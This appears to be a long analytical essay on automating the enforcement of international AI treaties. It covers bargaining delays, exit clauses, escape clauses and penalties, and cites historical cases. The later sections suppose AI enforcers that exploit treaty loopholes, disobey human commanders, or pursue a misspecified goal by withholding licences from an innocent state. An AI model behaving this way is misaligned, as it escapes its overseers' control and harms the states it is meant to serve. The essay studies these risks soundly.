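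Automation could leave other states worse off relative to the great powers than they are today. A small state that breaks a treaty now often benefits from other governments' hesitation, as a great power does. Automatic penalties would end that hesitation for both, but only the great power would still have nuclear weapons, control of key equipment and a say in the rules. The small state would face nearly certain punishment under a system that its most powerful members could still obstruct. It might accept this if it feared an uncontrolled AI race more. It would also have good reason to demand the evidence about the United States and China, since the draft guarantees only those two governments full access to the technical body's information.

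## Commitments that cannot be undone

A government that joins an enforcement system it cannot block is bound by the terms it signed, and the better the system works, the longer those terms will last. A government that fears its rivals will break their word would welcome this. But nobody can say how much a treaty on AI will benefit either side in twenty years, so governments have more reason to refuse a system that binds them permanently than a weak one.

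### Why strong enforcement makes bargaining harder

Many scholars of international cooperation have argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agreed that a long future helps states enforce a deal. But they have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and he showed that a long future can make choosing harder:

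1. Several possible deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, but the two sides prefer different ones.
2. If they expect that no deal would hold, the terms hardly matter, and neither side bargains seriously.
3. If they expect the deal to hold, whoever wins the argument enjoys the better terms for as long as the deal lasts.
4. While they argue, each side loses only the benefits that a deal would have brought in the meantime.
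5. The longer the deal will last, the more a side can gain by holding out, compared with the cost of another year's delay. Both sides therefore hold out longer.

Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Let D be the yearly difference between the better and the worse terms, W₁ and W₂ what the worse terms would be worth to each side compared with no deal, and r the rate at which leaders discount future benefits. If the sides don't settle at once, the average delay in years is

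D / (r × (W₁ + W₂)).

Suppose the better terms are worth 6 units a year and the worse terms 5. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and they have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. At a discount rate of only 2%, the average delay is five years and the chance falls to 18%. Advocates of an AI treaty can also take some comfort from the formula. If going without a deal is so dangerous that even the worse terms are worth 50 units a year, leaders with the 2% rate settle in six months on average.

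Better monitoring can also give states more to argue over. In Fearon's model, a side keeps to a deal only if its share is worth more than it could gain by cheating before the other side notices and responds. Suppose two states would share 1 unit a year under a deal and each lose 1 a year without it, cheating gains 10 a year until the response comes, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. If the response takes 15 months, only divisions between roughly 30–70 and 70–30 will hold. If it takes one month, any division will hold, even one that gives one side nothing. Near-perfect detection and an automatic response would therefore make many more deals possible, including very lopsided ones that one side would fight to get and the other to avoid.

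Trade talks seem to fit the argument. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon reads the early Cold War the same way. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". On this reading, better inspections would not have been enough to produce a deal in the 1950s, because Washington expected better terms if it waited.

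Fearon offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests of the theory. Trade rounds also drag on because they are complicated and because politicians want farmers' votes. His model allows only two possible deals, but in some models where negotiators can propose any compromise, they agree immediately. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks exclusion, as Britain did when France and Germany threatened to go ahead without it in the 1980s. That risk would not make the United States or China settle sooner, since an AI treaty without either would achieve little.

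### How treaties leave a way out

Most treaties reduce states' fear of being bound permanently by letting members leave. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of no international instrument that expressly forbids withdrawal. Some important treaties, however, have no clause that lets a party withdraw or suspend its obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that members may not leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

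The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which offers temporary relief (*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 2016). Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Fixed terms are more common than unlimited ones. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental agreements have a fixed term, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

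Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains limited treaty terms by uncertainty. Governments may not sign at all if they expect events to change what a treaty is worth to them, and she found that they choose limited terms more often when uncertainty is high. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term with renegotiation at the end let both sides sign. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last.

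A commitment with a fixed term can still be strong. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that the fixed-term coffee agreements probably required more of the United States than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. Governments sometimes accept permanence because a treaty is too vague to demand much of them. An AI enforcer would need precise rules, which would remove that reason for accepting permanence. The paper's figures don't show how many proposed treaties failed because they lacked an exit, since the sample contains only agreements that states concluded.

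The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined several of these devices. Under Article X, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events, but nobody has to agree with its explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany, among others, objected to giving up nuclear weapons for good, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide on an extension.

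In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to threaten to let it expire, in return for stronger reviews every five years and a promise of work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Those reviews have given them little leverage. The 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's obligations continue whether or not a review produces anything, so a review conference alone is a poor substitute for an end date.

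North Korea showed that an exit clause may do little to restrain a state that wants to leave. It gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other members never agreed on whether it had legally left, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

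Notice periods work better when a government's decision is still open to challenge at home. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017, before it took effect. Helfer also cites Koremenos's finding that treaties whose members have strong reasons to cheat tend to have longer notice periods.

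### What permanence costs

Suppose that a treaty is worth 10 units to a state now. Later it will be worth 10 with a probability of 70% and minus 40 with a probability of 30%, perhaps because a technology it restricts becomes vital to the state's defence. If the state can never leave, it expects

10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = 5.

If the state can leave when the treaty turns bad, it avoids the loss of 40 and expects 10 + 7 = 17 units. The right to leave is therefore worth 12 units. The state should accept a permanent treaty only if its partner's freedom to leave would lower its expected payoff by more than 12 units.

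How much the partner's freedom to leave harms a state depends mostly on what happens when the partner leaves. Suppose the partner also has a 30% chance of wanting to leave, for unrelated reasons. When coffee importers abandon a quota system, exporters lose little beyond future benefits, but a state that has stopped its AI research might be dangerously behind when its partner leaves. The table's third option requires a leaving state to stay for another tenth of the later period, and this warning reduces the harm to its partner from 50 to 20.

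| Terms | Expected value if a departure does no further harm | Expected value if a sudden departure does harm of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side can leave | 5 | 5 |
| Either can leave at once | 14.9 | −0.1 |
| Either can leave after notice | 13.9 | 7.9 |

A permanent commitment is better than a right to immediate exit if a sudden departure does more than 33 units of harm. Sudden departure from a treaty on dangerous AI might well do that much. But the state does better in both columns when it can leave after giving notice than when it can never leave, so the danger of sudden exit supports requiring notice more than it supports forbidding exit. This result would change if a few months' notice did not help the remaining side catch up.

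### An enforcer that does not tire

Even treaties with no end date have left governments some freedom in practice, because governments change, inspectorates lose funding, and members stop caring about rules they no longer need. An AI enforcer that does not age or drift could apply a rule long after everyone who wanted it had died. Where a human organisation would have stopped enforcing a clause, the AI would continue until the members formally changed it, and any member that benefited from the clause could refuse the change.

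Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could become more stable gradually, so nobody would have to choose this outcome at the start. A dominant group might first secure a few decades of stability and extend it later, as the technology improved and the group became surer of what it wanted to preserve. Much of the work is in the initial setup, such as establishing central enforcement of international agreements, or reorganising governments so that others can continuously vet their important AI systems. After that, making the arrangement last ten or a hundred times longer might take little extra effort. They also suggest that leaders might take the first steps only to stay safe in their own lifetimes, because AI could bring many upheavals within a few years.

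The essay *freeing thucydides* describes two ways competition between states could end. One country may outgrow all the others, or, if the outcome is uncertain, rivals may use AI to negotiate a settlement and give up their military power. The settlement could begin with small agreements, which the essay expects to grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because everyone would rather remove the threat of force for good than leave the balance open to challenge. It acknowledges that whoever held power at the time would shape the result, and that leaders with bad goals could lock those goals in.

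The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term became permanent, which is some evidence that limited commitments can become lasting ones. But governments that expect this will bargain over the first small agreement as if it were final. Suppose the better terms are worth 1 extra unit a year and leaders discount the future by 2% a year. Those terms are worth about 9 units over ten years and 50 if they last forever. If leaders see an 80% chance that a ten-year pact will become permanent, the better terms are worth about 42 units to them. Starting small therefore speeds agreement only if the parties believe the agreement might stay small.

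### The case for binding for good

A treaty can also be too short to prevent a war. In the earlier example from Powell's theory, the declining state B could get 0.48 a year by attacking now, 0.44 by waiting and 0.5 under a treaty that enforced an even split. Once the treaty expired, B's payoff would fall to 0.44. If B discounts the future by 5% a year, it prefers the treaty to an immediate attack only if the treaty lasts at least 22 years. At 2%, the minimum is 55 years. A five-year pact between a rising AI power and a declining one might therefore fail to reassure the declining one.

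Some bargains are possible only before the outcome is known. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insuring a house before lightning strikes. Two states with equal chances of winning an AI race might both prefer half the gains for certain to an even chance of everything or nothing. Once one has won, it has no selfish reason to share. An exit clause that let the winner leave at that point would make the bargain worthless, so the commitment must still bind the winner after the race ends.

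Finnveden and colleagues add that some things may be worth making permanent for their own sake, such as basic human rights. People might also want to permanently rule out using weapons that could destroy civilisation, since one lapse would be enough. But they warn that locking in bad or inflexible values could be a catastrophe. They find it plausible that an institution should resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

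That compromise is harder for rival states than for a single country, because the rivals have to agree on whose votes count. Still, a treaty could make a procedure permanent without making the rules permanent. It could forbid any one member from ever dismantling the enforcer by itself, while leaving the limits on AI open to change. That would protect a declining state from abandonment without committing everyone to a computing threshold set in 2026.

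### Sunset dates, staged powers and renewal

The simplest way to limit permanence is a sunset date, when the treaty ends unless its members renew it. This lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, and in Fearon's model states agree sooner when the deal is shorter. But the treaty may expire when relations are worst, as New START did in February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension of up to five years.

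*AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory note from the research group Forethought, recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement for a different kind of body, a coalition of democracies that builds AGI together and might end up governing the world. Its members would promise to renegotiate after a set number of years, when they would understand the problem better and could use AI to help design a solution. The precedent is Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The American participant held about 61% of the votes at first, but the permanent agreements capped each member's share at 40%. The United States therefore accepted a smaller role at renegotiation, although satellites did not threaten its survival and its partners were mostly friendly.

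Renewal requires a voting rule. Suppose a treaty has five members, each with an independent 90% chance of favouring renewal.

| Votes needed to renew | Chance of surviving one renewal | Chance of surviving three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 59% | 21% |
| Any four | 92% | 77% |
| Any three | 99% | 97% |

If renewal must be unanimous, any one member can end the treaty for all. If three votes are enough, the treaty will probably last, but two members may remain under an enforcer they voted to switch off. Forethought favours votes with fixed weights. Votes in proportion to population would let a country take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, but fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. The same trade-off would affect a treaty whose members renewed it every ten years.

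Members could instead grant the enforcer its powers in stages. For the first five years, the system might only report violations. If its reports proved accurate, it could then pause suspect computing clusters for a few days and might later impose lasting penalties. Each increase would need the consent of every member, while a smaller group could reduce the powers again. Members would learn about false alarms before those alarms did them much harm. However, they might never get past reporting, because a state that benefits from weak enforcement would refuse the next stage. Staging also does little for a state that needs protection now.

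### Leaving without cheating

Assuring states that they can leave weakens the promise they make to each other. A state that can leave at once doesn't need to cheat in secret, because it can comply until its engineers are ready, then withdraw and start the forbidden training run the same day. A state that inspectors catch cheating could also withdraw to escape the penalty.

Treaty law deals with part of this problem. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not its responsibility for earlier breaches. Many investment treaties also protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after termination. An AI treaty could likewise keep inspectors at a withdrawing state's data centres for several years and continue any penalty that had begun before the state gave notice.

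Automatic enforcement could be more useful for holding states to a withdrawal notice period than for punishing violations. Nobody could hold North Korea to its notice period, but chips that need a current licence would keep a departing state within the old limits until the period ended, unless it broke the locks. The state could still leave, but only slowly and visibly. It would also need convincing that the restrictions would end on the promised date, which depends on who can control the system.

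The parties could also charge a fee for leaving, using deposits that each side places where the other can seize them. Suppose the state in the earlier example, which might find itself with a treaty worth minus 40, could also gain 10 by leaving a harmless treaty. An exit fee of 20 would deter it from leaving a harmless treaty but still let it escape the bad one. Setting aside what its partner might do, the state would expect 11 units from joining, compared with 5 if leaving were impossible. If leaving were free, it would expect 24, because it would also gain the extra 10 by leaving a harmless treaty.

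An exit fee can deter states from deserting a good treaty and still let them leave a bad one only if a state would lose more by staying in the bad treaty than it could gain by deserting the good one. With AI, the gain from deserting could easily be larger. If the first state to leave could gain 100 units from a decisive lead, the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter desertion and reassure rivals. A state losing 40 under the treaty would then be better off staying.

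## Loss of political discretion

A government that intends to stay in a treaty may still want to break one of its rules temporarily. A recession or a close election can make a previously tolerable limit very hard to defend. The other members can usually let such a breach pass or punish it lightly, and they may hope for the same leniency later. Automatic enforcement would remove that choice for every member.

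### Penalties low enough to pay

Negotiators sometimes make enforcement weak on purpose. *Optimal Imperfection?* (Downs and Rocke, 1995) explains the weak penalties in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a way to cope with industries that lobby for protection only occasionally. In the model, if one country closes its market, the other retaliates for a fixed number of years before both return to free trade. Very long retaliation would deter more breaches, but a government under enough pressure would protect its industries anyway, and both countries would then lose many years of free trade. Negotiators who cannot predict that pressure therefore choose a shorter punishment that a government can bear, and accept less cooperation.

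*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analysed the escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise temporarily if it accepts a visible penalty. Nobody retaliates, and the government returns to the rule with its reputation intact. Let k be the penalty, B the gain from breaking the rule this year, and K the largest penalty the government would accept to stay in the treaty. The government complies if B is less than k. If B is greater, it accepts the penalty and stays, provided that k is no more than K. If both B and k exceed K, it breaks the rule and leaves for good.

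Suppose K is 60, and breaking the rule is worth 5 units in 80% of years, 30 in 15%, and 150 in the other 5%.

| Price (k) | Quiet year (gain 5) | Hard year (gain 30) | Crisis (gain 150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Breaks the rule and pays | Breaks the rule and pays | Breaks the rule and pays |
| 20 | Complies | Breaks the rule and pays | Breaks the rule and pays |
| 50 | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule and pays |
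| 100 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

At a price of 2 the treaty is meaningless, and at a price of 100 it collapses in the first crisis. If two such governments face crises independently, a treaty with the highest price lasts about ten years on average.

By Downs and Rocke's reasoning, negotiators who expected near-certain punishment would make it milder or promise less. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, certainty does no harm by itself, because a government that uses the clause always incurs the penalty, but a penalty above K ends the treaty. Automating an existing penalty without changing its size could therefore be a mistake. In the earlier example of near-perfect monitoring and a hesitant response, a violator facing a penalty of 100 lost only 19 on average. An automatic response would raise that average loss to about 90, well above 60. To keep it at 19, negotiators would have to cut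 the penalty to about 21.

A machine that could penalise a state even after the state left the agreement would remove the reason to leave, since the government would lose the 100 either way. But a government that foresaw such a crisis would count that loss beforehand and refuse to sign.

The history of trade and currency agreements fits the theory reasonably well. Governments that used GATT's main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and they invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the less burdensome anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism allowed devaluations less readily as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner present these cases as support and leave a systematic test to others.

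Arms control doesn't fit their argument well, because the main US–Soviet missile treaties had no clause allowing temporary breaches. They suggest that arms treaties face fewer sudden pressures at home, since the public is less organised and the armed forces often help to negotiate. If so, limits on AI would resemble trade agreements more than missile treaties, because the companies, investors and workers affected by the limits can lobby.

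However, arms treaties may also lack escape clauses because some breaches are irreversible. A government can remove a tariff after a year, but a forbidden AI model still exists after the training run ends. An escape clause might work for a rule on how many chips a company may use for ordinary commercial services, but it would be reckless for a ban on training the most dangerous systems.

The price must also exceed the usual gain from cheating, which creates the same difficulty as an exit fee. If one breach could bring a decisive military lead, there may be no price that is both high enough to deter it and low enough for a state to pay.

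### Two penalties that were meant to be automatic

The Glenn Amendment, an American law, came close to automatic enforcement. After Congress rewrote it in 1994, it required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device, and to stop American banks from lending to that state's government. The president could delay the sanctions for 30 days, but only Congress could cancel them.

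- On 11 and 13 May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May.
- Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed them on Pakistan too.
- On 14 July he signed an exemption for food-export credits, which the Senate had passed by 98 votes to none. American wheat growers had been about to lose a major customer.
- In October Congress let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year. He soon did so, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts.
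- In October 1999 Congress gave him waiver powers with no end date.
- On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on both countries. He needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

Both governments announced their tests, so nobody had to look for evidence, and sanctions followed within days. The sanctions still failed to deter either country, and much of the penalty was gone within six months. The pressure to relax it came from inside the United States, where farmers bore part of the cost of sanctions meant for Pakistan. Downs and Rocke's argument about violators does not cover pressure from inside the punishing country.

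Software could have kept the credits blocked in July 1998 despite the farmers' complaints, but it could not have stopped Congress from changing its own law. Only a rule that needed another state's consent to change could have done that. Under such a rule, the United States would have needed a foreign government's permission to help its own farmers, or to win over Pakistan in 2001, and no American president would readily accept that.

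The European Union tried to make penalties harder to stop by reversing the vote. Its members are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. Since 2011, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends a fine on a euro member for failing to correct a deficit, the fine stands unless a qualified majority of states rejects it within ten days. The idea resembles the snapback in the Iran deal. Its first serious test came in 2016:

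1. On 7 July the Commission concluded that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action against their deficits, which had been 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP in 2015.
2. On 12 July the finance ministers agreed, which gave the Commission 20 days to recommend a fine. The standard amount was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.
3. Both countries used their right to ask for a reduction.
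4. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their reforms and the difficult economy.
5. In early August the ministers let the recommendation stand.

The reversed vote made the fine of zero hard to overturn, since any state that wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change it. The drafters had made any fine the Commission proposed hard to block, but had left the amount to the Commission.

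A machine could have fined both countries 0.2% of GDP on the day the ministers gave their verdict, but it would have had more trouble reaching that verdict. Whether a government has taken "effective action" depends partly on how much of its deficit came from a weak economy, which economists can only estimate. It is also unclear whether the fines would have been wise, since Spain had only a caretaker government and Britain had just voted to leave the EU.

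Smaller penalties have been easier to impose. In July 2015 the EU fined Spain €18.9 million for misreporting the Valencia region's deficit, less than a hundredth of the fine Spain escaped a year later. False statistics are also easier to condemn than slow growth, so the size of the fine may not fully explain why it was imposed. In 2024 the EU cut the standard deficit fine to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, as Downs and Rocke would probably have advised.

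### Treaty words that need judgement

An AI agent could try to interpret a phrase such as "effective action" as a lawyer would. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or giving the treaty its own rules of interpretation and a tribunal to settle disputes.

Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider what the parties later agreed or did. The drafting history can confirm the result, or help if the meaning is still obscure or absurd. The Convention does not assign weights to these considerations, so two competent lawyers can follow all the rules and still disagree.

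Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a laboratory trains ten models just below the limit and merges them into one. This complies with the ordinary meaning of "training run" but probably defeats the treaty's purpose. An AI agent that follows the literal text will miss such loopholes or even look for them, which *Treaty-Following AI* lists among the dangers of AI agents. An agent that gives more weight to the purpose will close more loopholes, but it will also forbid things that no government agreed to ban.

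New technology has caused this kind of dispute before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop or test missile defences in space. In 1985 the Reagan administration, citing an agreed statement attached to the treaty, announced that the ban did not cover testing of lasers and other technologies based on new physical principles. Leading senators and some of the treaty's negotiators rejected this reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the stricter one. If an AI had ruled on the question in 1985, the losing side would have had a respectable legal argument against the ruling.

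Facts can be as hard to settle as the meaning of words. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and suspicion has fallen on Israel and South Africa. An AI might have put the chance of a test at, say, 70%. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether that was enough to trigger a penalty. If it were, and the AI's estimates were accurate, three in ten penalties imposed at 70% would fall on innocent states.

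A special tribunal could handle both problems, but it would probably need months, and a training run can be over in weeks. The parties would still have joint discretion, because the Vienna Convention lets them agree on an interpretation. Washington and Beijing could therefore settle the case of the merged models between themselves. The commitment is meant to remove each government's power to excuse itself alone, but that is the power a government under attack at home most wants to keep.

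### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The two governments that matter most for an AI treaty have spoken in favour of human control. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement to CNBC the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". His first wording covers even a drone's choice of route, but his last might not cover a small air raid.

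China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

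The two sides had put more modest commitments in writing after Xi's visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to both governments' published accounts, President Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

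None of these statements is about treaty enforcement. Read literally, though, they would affect some automatic responses and leave others alone.

| Automatic response | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Humans involved in launching a "major military operation" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting a violation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Letting civilian chip licences lapse | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear if no government can override it |
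| A military AI agent refusing an order that breaches the treaty | Unclear | Allowed | Probably excluded |
| Cyberattack on a data centre | Excluded | Depends on its scale | Probably excluded |
| Missile strike | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

A military agent that refuses an order is the most awkward case for an AI treaty, because it is designed to make a government keep its promises by disobeying a human commander. A general who opposed such agents could quote Xi in support.

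The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean an officer who studies the evidence for an hour, one who has 30 seconds to press a button, or the officials who wrote the rule five years earlier. Even Kahn's doomsday machine would have had human involvement in the last sense. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what either country would refuse, although a leader who has publicly promised human control would be embarrassed to sign away the power to stop an attack.

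### Who benefits from leniency

Governments often use discretion to excuse the powerful and their friends. In November 2003, EU finance ministers suspended the deficit procedure against France and Germany, although both were breaking the EU's deficit rules. The EU's highest court annulled part of that decision the following July, but by then the immediate threat to the two countries had passed. In May 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, said it had given France leeway on its budget "because it is France". Two months later, Spain and Portugal could reasonably cite that precedent.

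The unexplained flash of 1979 raises the same suspicion. American law already provided for cutting off aid to a non-nuclear state that tested a bomb, and Israel was one of the largest recipients of American aid. The panel may have been right about the satellite, but a finding against Israel would have been very inconvenient for President Carter, who had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt that year.

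Some scholars doubt that punishment is the right response to most breaches. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises the "managerial" view that states generally comply with their treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means, so a machine that punished every breach would mostly punish governments that had tried to comply. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) replied that treaties which demand real changes in behaviour tend to have stronger enforcement. In the environmental agreements it examined, the correlation between the two was 0.74. This does not prove that enforcement caused the deeper cooperation, but it makes it hard to argue that ambitious treaties need no enforcement.

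An escape clause answers the complaint about favouritism better than a waiver, which lets other governments decide whom to forgive. Under an escape clause, any member can break the rule by paying a known price, and the others need only check that it has paid. Rosendorff and Milner point out that this requires no outside enforcer, because a member pays voluntarily to keep its place in the agreement. AI verification could confirm the payment without any power to punish.

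The price also discourages false excuses. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies governments that privately know how much political pressure they face. Satellites cannot measure how close a cabinet is to collapse, but a government that is pretending to have a crisis will be less willing to pay.

Members would not all want the same penalty for using the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner expect a state that can absorb shocks to want a high penalty, and one that interest groups can easily capture to want a low one. They also suspect that elected leaders are more vulnerable to sudden pressure. If so, the United States might want a lower penalty than China, and each would see the other's proposal as self-serving.

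### Graded penalties and time for review

The price of breaking the rule could rise with each breach. Suppose the first breach in five years costs 10 units and each further one costs twice as much as the last. A government with one real emergency would pay 10. One that broke the rule every year would pay 310 over the five years, which should deter any government that sees the clause as a cheap licence. Software could apply this schedule easily because it would only need to count breaches.

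Graded penalties also reduce the damage from mistakes, but a human review can catch some mistakes before the penalty takes effect. The question is how long the review should take. In the earlier example, 84% of the alarms that an inspector confirmed were real. Suppose that penalising an innocent state does 100 units of harm, each day of delay lets a guilty state do 1 unit of harm, and reviewers catch 90% of the remaining false alarms without ever clearing a guilty state.

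Without a review, the expected harm per confirmed alarm is 16 units. A ten-day review lowers it to 10, of which 8.4 comes from the delay. A review that takes more than about 17 days does more harm than good. The immediate pause proposed earlier for suspect clusters might reduce the harm from each day of delay to 0.1 units. The expected harm with a ten-day review would then be about 2.4 units, plus whatever an innocent state loses from the pause.

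Reviewers must draw on information that the software doesn't use. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A reviewer who only reads the software's summary is unlikely to catch its errors, and may stop trying after a long series of correct alarms.

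The review's voting rules would determine how much discretion governments regained. If every member of the panel had to approve a penalty, each great power would regain its veto. If the penalty went ahead unless a majority objected, a government would need allies to escape it. The treaty would also have to set a minimum penalty, because the EU adopted this second kind of rule and still ended up with a fine of zero.

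## An enforcer that escapes its makers' control

A review panel can correct an enforcer's mistakes only if the enforcer obeys the panel. Suppose a treaty's licensing system stops renewing chip licences in Brazil, which has broken no rule. The organisation that runs the system may have exceeded its mandate, perhaps by deciding that the treaty's purpose requires it to stop research that the text allows. One member may have bribed an engineer to gain control of the system and use it against a trade rival. Or the AI may be pursuing something other than its task. If its training rewarded it for missing few violations, it may have learned to withhold licences because chips without them can't be used to break the rules.

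The Brazilian government would see the same dark data centres in each case, but the remedies differ and can conflict. A mandate that nobody can alter protects members from ambitious staff and from capture, but makes a faulty AI hard to repair. If officials can override the AI, they can protect members from its faults, but a state that wants to capture the system then has more people to bribe.

### Why states keep international bodies weak

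Governments had this worry long before AI. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, calls it the Frankenstein problem. States create an organisation to serve their interests, but the authority that makes it useful also allows it to misbehave. Once it exists, no single member controls it. Changing its course may take a large majority or unanimity, which leaves the staff room to pursue their own goals.

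Guzman uses this risk to explain why there are hundreds of international organisations, most of them with narrow tasks. Members can define a narrow task precisely, so they notice sooner when the organisation strays from it, and the organisation can do less harm. When the task has to be broad, states usually limit the organisation's power otherwise. The World Trade Organization covers goods, services and intellectual property, but in practice its members decide by unanimity. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on almost anything by majority vote, but these are not binding. The bodies that can change states' legal obligations, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, mostly work in narrow technical fields. Guzman treats the European Union and the Security Council as special cases.

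An AI enforcer would need strong powers, so by this reasoning states would insist on a very narrow task. But the task may be hard to keep narrow. In trade, a body that limited only tariffs would achieve little, because a government could protect its industries equally well with import quotas, subsidies or health rules. The trade system therefore had to cover all of them. Developers could similarly make up for a limit on computing power with substitutes such as better algorithms, and each substitute would be a reason to widen the enforcer's mandate.

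Guzman's main example of an organisation acting against a member is South Africa, which helped found the United Nations in 1945. Its government had good reason to think that the Security Council would not interfere with its racial policies. The Council could issue binding orders only after finding a threat to peace, the Charter protected domestic affairs, and the United States, a permanent member, also had racial segregation. Three decades later the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa. Guzman calls the apartheid regime abhorrent and welcomes whatever the Council did to end it. But he points out that a state joining such a body cannot predict how others will use the body's powers decades later, even when the limits on those powers seem firm.

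Leaving a treaty may not free a state from enforcement either. After losing several cases, the United States withdrew in 2005 from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over consular disputes, but this did not undo the earlier rulings. South Africa could not have escaped sanctions by quitting the UN. Similarly, a state that quit an AI treaty would still be subject to the enforcer if its chips needed the enforcer's licences.

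Guzman thinks that states have been too cautious. He expects that stronger organisations would give individual states more to regret, but that better cooperation on the world's largest problems would be worth it. His optimism is hard to extend to an AI enforcer. Members of ordinary organisations can apply pressure by withholding their dues, lobbying the staff or threatening to leave, and automation would be designed to weaken that pressure.

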